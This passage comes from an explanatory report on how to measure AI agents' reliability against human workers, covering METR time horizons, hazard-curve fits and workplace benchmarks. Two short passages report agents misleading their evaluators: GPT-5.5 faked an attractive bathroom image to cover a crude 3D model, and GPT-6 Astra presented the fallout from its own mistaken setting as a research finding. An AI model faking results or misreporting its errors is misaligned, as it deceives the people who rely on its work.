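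The complaint about the tasks is based largely on METR's own list of differences between its suite and ordinary work. A program scores every result, which limits how open-ended a task can be. No task involves working with or against another agent, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. An invoice dispute differs on several of these points, because the supplier may argue back and the company may not be able to recover a wrong payment.

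METR accepts most of this. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than paid work and says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when the researchers judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Developers have seen a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do at work.

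METR answers that the human testers are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This is a good answer to doubts about their competence, but it doesn't address Witkin's point that there are few of them and they may not be typical. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the chart's creators has defended its central findings against critics of the method.

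If the testers are faster than most engineers, the human times will be too short, and so will the horizons. If they are slow because they have never seen the project before, both will be too long. The ranking of the models would be much the same in either case, since every model is measured on the same tasks with the same human times.

Witkin has good reason to object to reading the chart as a forecast for office work in general. But he goes too far in saying that it is hard to find anything of substance in it. The time humans need for METR's tasks does predict whether agents succeed at them, and the ranking holds under a different statistical method. Still, the chart can't give the company a success rate for invoice disputes.

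### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has also estimated time horizons in fields outside its main suite, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. For example, if an agent had a 12-hour horizon in software and one 100 times shorter in another field, its horizon in that field would be about seven minutes.

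The method hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2025 METR study by Kwa and Cheng, who found that human time had little connection with success on questions about videos. A video may take an hour to watch, but the question about it may be easy. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A company whose work is like this can't rely on a horizon, because the fitted curve would be nearly flat.

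Researchers outside METR have used the same formula on other tests. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits it to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It recommends treating the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on who supplied the human times, the kind of task, and which problems each model attempted. A curve with a different shape ranked the models in nearly the same order.

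### Fitting a curve to a company's own cases

A company can avoid many of these problems by measuring the agent's time horizon on the company's own work. It needs 30 to 100 past cases, ranging from short to long, with the time ordinary staff take on each case and the agent's result. The staff already know the suppliers and the software, so their times will match the job better than METR's do.

Suppose the invoice company picks 100 old disputes, 20 at each of five lengths, runs the agent once on each, and fits METR's formula to the results. The table's last column gives the break-even rate at each length, assuming that a clerk costs $50 an hour, the agent costs $3 a case and a wrong result costs $1,100.

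| Clerk's time | Disputes the agent got right | Success rate on the fitted curve | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 20 of 20 | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| 15 minutes | 19 of 20 | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 minutes | 18 of 20 | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| 1 hour | 16 of 20 | 82.3% | 92.7% |
| 2 hours | 14 of 20 | 67.5% | 88.2% |

The fitted β is 0.81. The 80% horizon is about 68 minutes, and the 50% horizon is about 3 hours 45 minutes. For a typical dispute, which takes 30 minutes, the curve gives a 91.3% success rate. This is below the 95% the company requires, even though the 50% horizon is more than seven times the length of the dispute.

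The break-even rate falls as disputes get longer, because the agent saves more of a clerk's time on each, but the agent's success rate falls faster. On these figures, the agent is good enough only for disputes that take a clerk less than about 15 minutes. If longer disputes involve larger invoices, a mistake on them would cost more than $1,100, and the calculation would overstate the agent's value for those disputes.

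For half-hour disputes, 18 correct results out of 20, taken alone, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. The fitted curve narrows this range to between 82% and 96% because it also uses the results at other lengths. That range still includes 95%, so the company can't yet rule the agent out or approve it. If the whole test had only 30 disputes, in the same proportions, the range would be about 69% to 98%. The 50% horizon is even less certain and could be off by a factor of almost three in either direction, partly because no dispute in the test took a clerk more than two hours. The company should use the curve to find the lengths at which the agent starts to struggle, and then run a larger test on the disputes it wants to hand over.

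Timing one clerk on each dispute would take about 78 hours and cost around $3,900. METR's practice of timing about four people would cost four times as much, but the company could time two or three clerks on a sample of the disputes to see how much their times differ. Like METR, it should drop timings from clerks who reached the wrong answer. It should also remove the old decisions and payments from the records that the agent can search.

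Before anyone works on a new dispute, the company also has to estimate how long it would take. The number of invoice lines or deliveries might predict this, and the company can check how well using the 100 timed disputes. If the agent does no worse on long disputes than on short ones, the company should compare its results by kind of dispute or by supplier instead of by length.

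## How success falls as tasks get longer

METR publishes 50% and 80% time horizons, but the company with the invoice disputes needs an agent that is right 95% of the time. Estimating a 95% horizon from a published one requires assuming a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. Curves with the same 50% horizon can have 95% horizons that differ tenfold, which is enough to reverse the company's decision.

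### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a default model of how AI agents fail, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. He later called this the simplest model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

The chance of a fatal error per minute, given none so far, is the hazard rate, λ. If λ never changes, the agent gets through a task of t minutes with a chance of e^(−λt). At the 50% horizon, h50, that chance is one half, so λ = ln 2/h50. The success rate is then:

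S(t) = 2^(−t/h50)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, with h50 as the half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Its horizon at any other success rate p is:

h_p = h50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 95% horizon 0.074 times, and the 99% horizon 0.0145 times. Beyond that, each tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9% reliability, makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

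METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes when it reviewed its methods in March. If the hazard is constant, the model's 95% horizon is 53 minutes. It would succeed on about 97% of half-hour tasks, matching the clerks, so the company could use it. METR's tasks come from software work, so applying the result to invoices only illustrates the arithmetic.

Even with this curve, the answer is uncertain. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, which would put its 95% horizon anywhere between 22 minutes and almost five hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the 50% horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 95% horizon would then be 32 minutes, barely longer than a dispute takes.

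### An error budget for each step

A constant hazard makes sense if a task is a chain of steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If an agent completes each of n independent steps with a chance of q, it completes the whole task with a chance of q^n. To reach an overall success rate of p, it needs:

q = p^(1/n)

If settling a dispute takes 50 steps, an agent must get 99.9% of the steps right to settle 95% of disputes correctly. An agent that got 99% of the steps right would settle only 61% of disputes correctly.

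The same formula gives the number of steps an agent can take before its overall success rate drops below 95%. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps can take five, one that makes errors on 0.1% can take 51, and one that makes errors on 0.01% can take 512. Removing unnecessary steps helps as much as making the agent more accurate. If the company cut the steps from 50 to 25 by giving the agent the matching order and delivery record at the start, the agent could make errors twice as often per step and have about the same overall success rate.

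This budget assumes that any error makes the task fail and that every step is equally risky. In practice, an agent may misread a date, notice that the delivery seems to come before the order, and look again. The budget is useful for spotting designs with little chance of working, but it tends to underestimate how often agents that can correct themselves will succeed.

### Three curves for one model

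The constant-hazard model predicts that if the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, its 80% horizon should be 231 minutes. METR's estimate is much shorter, at 76 minutes after a correction for errors in the human times. METR says the correction added 9%, so the original estimate was about 70 minutes.

The constant-hazard model fit earlier agents better. The best agents of spring 2025 had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes (Ho 2025, *Where's my ten minute AGI?*), compared with the 19 minutes the model predicts.

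Two other curves can pass through both horizons, because each has an extra number that controls its slope. One is METR's logistic curve, which can also be written as:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h50)^b), so h_p = h50 × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

Here b is the slope β from METR's formula divided by ln 2. The other is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h50)^k), so h_p = h50 × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k)

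If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is greater than 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is less than 1, the hazard falls with time. With k = 0.6, for example, the hazard after 100 minutes is 40% of what it was after 10 minutes.

For Opus 4.6, horizons of 719 and 70 minutes give b = 0.60 and k = 0.49. The table compares the three curves.

| | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
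|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 231 minutes | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 109 minutes | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 95% horizon | 53 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 97% | 87% | 86% |
| Success on 24-hour tasks | 25% | 40% | 38% |

On the logistic and Weibull curves, the agent's success rate on a half-hour dispute is well below 95%. At an 87% success rate, it would get 26 of the 200 disputes wrong each week, compared with about six if the hazard were constant. On very long tasks, however, a falling hazard makes success more likely than a constant one would.

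The constant-hazard curve is off by a factor of three at a measured point, so the company shouldn't rely on its estimate of 53 minutes for the 95% horizon. The other two curves' estimates of that horizon are also guesses, because neither published horizon is for a success rate near 95%.

The choice of curve matters much less when a company has tested the agent on its own cases. In the invented test of 100 disputes, the logistic curve and a constant hazard with the same 50% horizon both give a 91% success rate on half-hour disputes, and their 95% horizons are 18 and 17 minutes. The slope happened to be near the one a constant hazard implies, and the company had results on short disputes to check the curve against.

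### What METR's results can settle

Hamilton (2026) fitted both the Weibull and the logistic curve to METR's results in January, and updated the analysis in February when METR released new data. He found that k was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. For the best models, k was between 0.6 and 0.9. For the people who had attempted METR's tasks, it was about 0.37, so their success fell more slowly than the models' as tasks got longer.

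Ord accepted that this evidence overturned his earlier model because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him. A constant hazard is a special case of the Weibull curve, so the Weibull curve always fits at least as well.

The answer in the invoice case could depend on the value of k. If the 50% horizon is 719 minutes, an agent reaches 95% on half-hour tasks only if k is above about 0.82. Hamilton's range for the best models includes 0.82, although Ord describes the values as clustered around 0.6, which would give a success rate of about 90%.

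METR's results aren't enough to tell whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others, while a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The two curves almost coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the information is, but diverge at very high and very low rates. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. In the table above, the two differ by less than a factor of three because both curves have to pass through the same two points.

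Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it a more plausible account of how agents fail, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably unrelated. A company that needs 99% success would therefore do better to test the agent directly on tasks of the length it cares about, which takes 299 cases without an error.

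Hamilton also found no link between a model's size and its k. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but that hazard did not fall more steeply as a task went on. He warns that the estimates rest on limited data. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. The estimate was similar to those for other models, which he says puzzles him.

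### Reasons for a falling hazard

METR's results show whether a run succeeded and how long the task takes a person, but not when the agent went wrong. Hamilton finds a falling hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones, and he notes that the data can't separate a task's length from its difficulty. His finding therefore doesn't imply that an agent becomes less error-prone as it works through a particular task.

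A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour, half are easy, with a 50% horizon of 100 hours, and the hazard is constant within each group. Overall, the agent succeeds on 85% of half-hour tasks and 75% of one-hour tasks, but success then levels off, at 47% for eight-hour tasks and 45% for 16-hour ones. Almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy group.

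If this is the explanation, an average curve describes neither kind of task, and the company should sort its disputes by kind rather than length. METR's results at least partly support this explanation, since an agent that repeats a task tends to succeed every time or fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian's model also allows for it, because two tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty.

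Agents may also recover from mistakes. On a long task, an agent has time to notice that a program doesn't run or that a total doesn't match, and try again. Hamilton suggests that people have a lower k because they are better at correcting errors. A company that believed this explanation would give its agent time to fix mistakes and ways to discover them, such as a rule that rejects any payment larger than the invoice.

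The third possibility is that some of the short tasks are faulty. If a task has a broken check or unclear instructions, even an excellent agent may fail it. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there have a large effect on the fit. They flatten the curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

METR measured the effect by counting every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. METR (2026) describes a more extreme case in an article on the limits of its time horizons. If faulty tasks capped every model's score at 98%, METR would estimate their 99% horizons as zero.

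A company should therefore read an agent's failures on easy cases one by one before rejecting it for them. But the failures may also be real mistakes by the agent. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, and an agent may have a similar minimum failure rate.

### Does the agent fail under every method?

METR tried several other ways of handling the same results. The last two columns of this table come from putting METR's two horizons for Opus 4.6 into the logistic formula.

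| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | Success on 30-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 5 minutes | 87% |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes | 10 minutes | 89% |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 15 minutes | 91% |
| Failures under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours | Over 2 hours | Over 20 minutes | About 94% |

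The correction for human times matters because those times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert guesses it used for some tasks are within a factor of four. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, since it works by adding more error to the data and then extrapolating backwards.

The shared slope gave the best predictions in METR's tests, so 91% is perhaps the best single estimate in the table. All four methods put the agent below 95%. The alternatives to the standard method give shorter 50% horizons but longer 95% horizons, so a ranking by 50% horizon can mislead a company that needs high reliability.

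The 95% horizons look more different than they are. They fall in or near the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes with task length, so a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. The success rate at 30 minutes is the steadier number to compare.

### Experiments on long tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) deliberately varied the length of tasks in *Beyond pass@1*. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten open models three times on each task with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. Agents got partial credit for finishing part of a task.

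In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it hardly fell, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some of those documents resemble the records in an invoice dispute, so task length may predict scores less well for the company than for a software firm. But even 0.74 is a poor score, and the scores include partial credit, so they don't show how many tasks the agents completed. The task lengths are mostly estimates, which the researchers checked against their own times on a sample.

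A version of the scaffold that gave the agent a memory of earlier events didn't improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, and it lowered some. The researchers also found "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress, in up to 19% of runs. Meltdowns were most common with the strongest models, and the researchers suggest this is because those models attempt more ambitious plans.

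Khanal and colleagues detect a meltdown from a sudden rise in the variety of tools an agent uses within a few steps. A sensible change of approach could cause the same rise. An agent that repeats one tool call forever would not cause it, even though the researchers count that as a meltdown. A company could use such an alarm to pause a run for a person to look at, but it would first need to check how often the alarm is right.

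*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested how well models carry out a long plan when they don't have to devise it or draw on outside knowledge. Each model received a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn it was given some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Small models that were almost perfect on a single step failed much sooner than large ones, because tiny differences in step accuracy add up over a long chain.

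Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. The model made more errors next when the record contained more of them. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before each answer largely avoided it.

Errors that lead to more errors would make the hazard rise, but METR's results suggest that it falls. Both findings can be true because the adding task gave the models no sign that a total was wrong, while programming tools flag many mistakes. Companies benefit from keeping errors out of the agent's working record. If a check finds a wrong amount halfway through a dispute, restarting from the last correct point is probably safer than leaving the mistake in the record and asking the agent to continue.

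### Splitting a task and voting on each step

If a task's steps are separate, a company can make each one more reliable by repeating it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) did this with a system called MAKER, which they tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils it.

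MAKER made a separate call to a small language model for every move, giving the model only the current position and what it needed to choose the next move. The system repeated each call until one answer led by a set number of votes. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. It completed the whole solution without an error.

The arithmetic explains why a small lead is enough. Suppose each call is right with a chance of q, the calls are independent, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins by a lead of m votes with a chance of:

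1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)^m)

If 0.2% of calls are wrong, a system that doesn't vote has almost no chance of finishing a million moves. If it repeats each call until one answer leads by three votes, the error rate per move falls to about eight in a billion, and the chance of finishing is about 99%. If 1% of calls are wrong, the same rule gives only about a 34% chance, so the system needs a larger lead.

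This works for the puzzle because each move depends only on the current position, every move has one correct answer, and the rule for finding it is known in advance. The calls must also make different mistakes, because if every call gives the same wrong answer for a position, that answer wins the vote.

Some steps in an invoice dispute are like this, such as reading a total, finding the matching order or comparing two quantities. Several calls can vote on the answer to each one. If a dispute had 50 such steps and each call were right 99% of the time, accepting an answer only once it led by two votes would raise the overall success rate from 61% to 99.5%, but would take at least twice as many calls.

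Other steps require judgement, such as deciding whether a supplier's email amounts to a new claim or whether an old discount still applies, and the answer may depend on everything else in the case. If all copies of the agent misjudge the same 6% of disputes in the same way, voting on the other steps can't raise its success rate above 94%. The company should split off the parts it can check and measure how reliably the agent handles the remaining judgement as a single task.

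### Marcus's objection to the 50% horizon

After METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, some commentators said the model had outgrown the test. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95%. He argued that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a chart with a 50% bar doesn't address it "at all". We also have no data at 95% or 99% to show that those horizons will keep growing.

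The 50% and 80% horizons have followed parallel trends, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Hamilton's results give this some support. In his fits, newer models improved because their hazard fell by the same factor at every length, while k hardly changed. When that happens, horizons grow by the same factor at every success rate.

The 80% horizon is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because METR reads both horizons off one curve with two adjustable numbers. METR acknowledges that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates. Better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon by making the curve flatter. The same article says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

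A model with a longer 50% horizon usually has a longer 80% horizon too, so Marcus's "at all" goes too far. But he is right that a company can't tell from the chart whether an agent is reliable enough today. If the two horizons grew in parallel, the gap between them would also stay the same. With the standard logistic slope for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 140 times the 95% horizon. An agent would then need a 50% horizon of about 70 hours to succeed on 95% of half-hour tasks, compared with less than seven hours if the hazard were constant.

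## Comparing agents with human performance

The invoice company's required success rate of 95% depends on how often its clerks are right, so the company needs reliable success rates for both the clerks and the agent. Some published comparisons measure how often people succeed, but others measure only how long they take. In others, a judge decides whose work is better.

Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of four hours on the company's disputes and correctly settles 90% of those that take a person half an hour. A senior clerk compares its replies with the clerks' replies, without knowing who wrote which, and prefers the agent's in 60% of cases. Only the success rate shows how many errors the agent would make. The time horizon measures how hard a dispute the agent can manage, based on how long it would take a person, and the preference may only show that the agent writes clear, polite letters.

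### How often people fail on METR's tasks

People fail METR's tasks too, but their failures don't directly affect the time horizon, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts. If six people out of ten fail a task and the other four finish it in about an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An agent that succeeds in half its runs on that task does better than the people did. An agent's 50% horizon is therefore not the task length at which it becomes worse than people.

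METR's time horizons page gives no human failure rate, but METR researchers published one for some of the longest tasks in the suite. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk and colleagues asked 61 experts to work on AI research problems for eight hours at a time. The experts scored above zero in 82% of their 71 attempts, but matched or beat the designers' own strong solution in only 24%.

These were hard, open-ended problems, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a clerk fails at familiar work. METR's testers work as fast as they can, so they may also abandon a task that an employee would have finished by the end of the week.

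### What makes a human baseline sound

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the agent, under stated conditions. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 such baselines against a checklist covering the choice of participants, the test conditions, the analysis and the reporting. They concluded that researchers' usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support many claims that AI outperforms people.

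A comparison with human performance depends most on which people were tested. On OSWorld, the desktop-computer benchmark, the human score of 72.4% came from computer science students who hadn't used the software before. An agent that beats 72.4% is better than a capable beginner, but it could still be worse than someone who uses the software every day. The invoice company should therefore test the clerks who do the work now. It should test several of them, because results from 300 disputes settled by two clerks would mainly reflect the skill of those two.

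Time and pay affect how much effort people make. If the company pays the clerks a flat fee per dispute, they have a reason to rush. If they know the test will decide whether they keep their jobs, they may check everything twice. Decisions from ordinary working weeks avoid both problems, provided someone re-examines them for errors.

People and agents also need the same instructions and tools, including access to colleagues. Suppose a clerk settles 90 out of 100 disputes alone, 88 of them correctly, and asks a colleague about the other ten, getting nine of those right. The clerk's usual success rate is 97%. On a test that bans questions, the clerk might score only 93%, and an agent that scored 94% would appear to be better.

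The company must decide beforehand how to count unfinished cases. When a clerk passes a difficult dispute to a manager, the clerk has neither made a wrong payment nor settled the dispute. The fairest approach is to report correct, wrong and handed-over cases separately for both the clerks and the agent. If the company left out the cases that clerks hand over but counted the same cases against the agent, the clerks would look better than they are.

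### GDPval and blind preference

OpenAI's GDPval compares AI models with professionals on finished pieces of work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, across 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work and completed each one. Other experts in the same occupation compared the professionals' answers with the models' answers without knowing which was which.

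In the original 2025 study, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI has since moved to a longer internal version of the test. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on that version than its predecessor, but this doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

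These percentages measure how often graders judged the agent's work to be at least as good as the expert's, not how often the agent succeeded. If an agent and an expert were equally good and the graders called a fifth of the comparisons a tie, the agent would win or tie 60% of the time. An agent at 83% may still make serious mistakes in the remaining 17%, and the graders may have missed errors in some of the answers they preferred.

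An answer can lose a comparison and still be useful. Experts who rated a sample of GPT-5's losing answers for OpenAI judged about 70% acceptable or good and about 3% catastrophic, meaning that the answer could have done real harm. A company would care far more about that 3% than about which answer read better.

Experts also disagree with each other. Pairs of human graders gave the same verdict in 71% of GDPval comparisons, so one grader's verdict is weak evidence about a single piece of work. Averaging hundreds of comparisons reduces this noise, but it can't correct for tastes the graders share, such as a preference for neat formatting.

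### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and web applications. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, the median project cost $200 and people took 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

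The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in mid-2026. Welingelichte Kringen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about six points either way, so chance can't explain the rise.

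Some sources give an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

Part of the improvement comes from the scaffold. In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, it also added a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the $600 that clients paid on average. A client would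 also have had to identify which deliveries were acceptable, since only about one in six were.

Judging agents' work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall score for four older models matched the human evaluators' score. But it passed far too many projects by newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice. The AI judge still ranked the agents in almost the same order as people did, so it could help a company choose between two agents but not decide whether either is good enough.

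The results also show that, for some kinds of work, the time a person needs is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. Success rates on the index don't fall as projects take people longer. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate a time horizon for the index.

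### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

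Epoch's staff scored the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

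Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

The standard is demanding, and it isn't a measured human success rate; some employees' first drafts would probably need revision too. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could now produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep the test difficult, but it means that agents can keep failing the test while taking over more of the organisation's work.

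### Why the results differ so much

| Test | What counts as success | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A blinded expert rates the work as good as or better than another expert's | 83% for GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators judge that a client would accept the work as at least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| Epoch's work tasks | The work meets every criterion for an employee | None of six models, November 2026 |

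The differences aren't due to some models being newer. GPT-5.5 came out after GPT-5.4, yet it passed only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 completed two fifths of those projects and still fell short of Epoch's standard.

The scoring explains some of the gap. If a task has ten criteria and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, but an agent can still meet a high share of them on average while fully completing almost no tasks. GDPval's standard is lower, since its graders can prefer an answer that still needs correcting.

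The comparisons also cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of documents, and its instructions contain nearly everything the model needs. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require specialised software and large sets of files that must fit together, such as a house design that must be consistent from every side. At Epoch, agents had to gather background and judge what colleagues would find useful, and they did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Even so, Brand and Burnham consider the tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026).

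Like a GDPval task, an invoice dispute involves a few documents and a written answer. But its success check is closer to Epoch's, because a courteous reply with the wrong amount is wrong even if a grader likes it.

### Testing whether the agent is no worse

The company can use a non-inferiority test to see whether it can rule out that the agent is worse than its clerks by more than a stated margin. This is more useful than testing for a significant difference, which often finds none simply because the sample is small. Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to check that a cheaper drug isn't appreciably worse than the standard one.

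Let p_H be the clerks' true success rate, p_A the agent's, and δ the largest shortfall the company will accept. The agent passes if the upper 95% confidence bound on p_H − p_A is below δ. The company must set δ before the test. The break-even formula gives a δ of two percentage points, the gap between the clerks' 97% and the required 95%.

If clerks and agent work on separate random samples of disputes, the number needed for each is approximately:

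n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_H(1 − p_H)] / [δ − (p_H − p_A)]²

Here z_α is 1.645, which limits the risk of passing an agent exactly at the margin to 5%, and z_β is 0.842, which gives an agent with the assumed success rate an 80% chance of passing. With clerks at 97%, the answer depends heavily on how good the agent really is:

| Agent's true success rate | Disputes needed for each side |
|---|---|
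| 96% | 4,174 |
| 97% | 900 |
| 98% | 335 |

The earlier test of 601 cases against a fixed bar of 95% took the clerks' 97% as given. This test needs 900 cases for each side because it also has to measure the clerks. The margin affects the sample size even more. If an error costs $10,000, the break-even margin shrinks to 0.22 points and the test needs more than 74,000 disputes for each side, about seven years of work for the agent's side alone.

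### Giving both sides the same cases

Pairing makes the test much smaller. The company gives the agent disputes that clerks have also decided, so 900 disputes can serve both sides instead of 1,800. The number drops further if clerks and agent tend to fail on the same disputes, because only the disputes where one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Let b be the share of cases that only the clerk gets right and c the share that only the agent gets right. If the two sides are equally good overall, then:

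n = (z_α + z_β)² × (b + c)/δ²

| Disputes that both get wrong | Disputes that only one gets right | Disputes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 928 |
| 0.09%, if their errors are unrelated | 5.8% | 900 |
| 1.5% | 3% | 464 |
| 2% | 2% | 310 |

The last figure is optimistic because the company could expect only about six useful disagreements in 310 disputes, too few for the formula to be accurate. The company should plan for more cases and use an exact method.

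Pairing also reduces the grading needed. When the clerk and the agent reach the same decision, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't change the difference in their accuracy. A senior clerk has to grade only the cases where they disagree, without seeing who gave which answer. However, the company then learns only how the agent compares with its clerks, not how often either is right.

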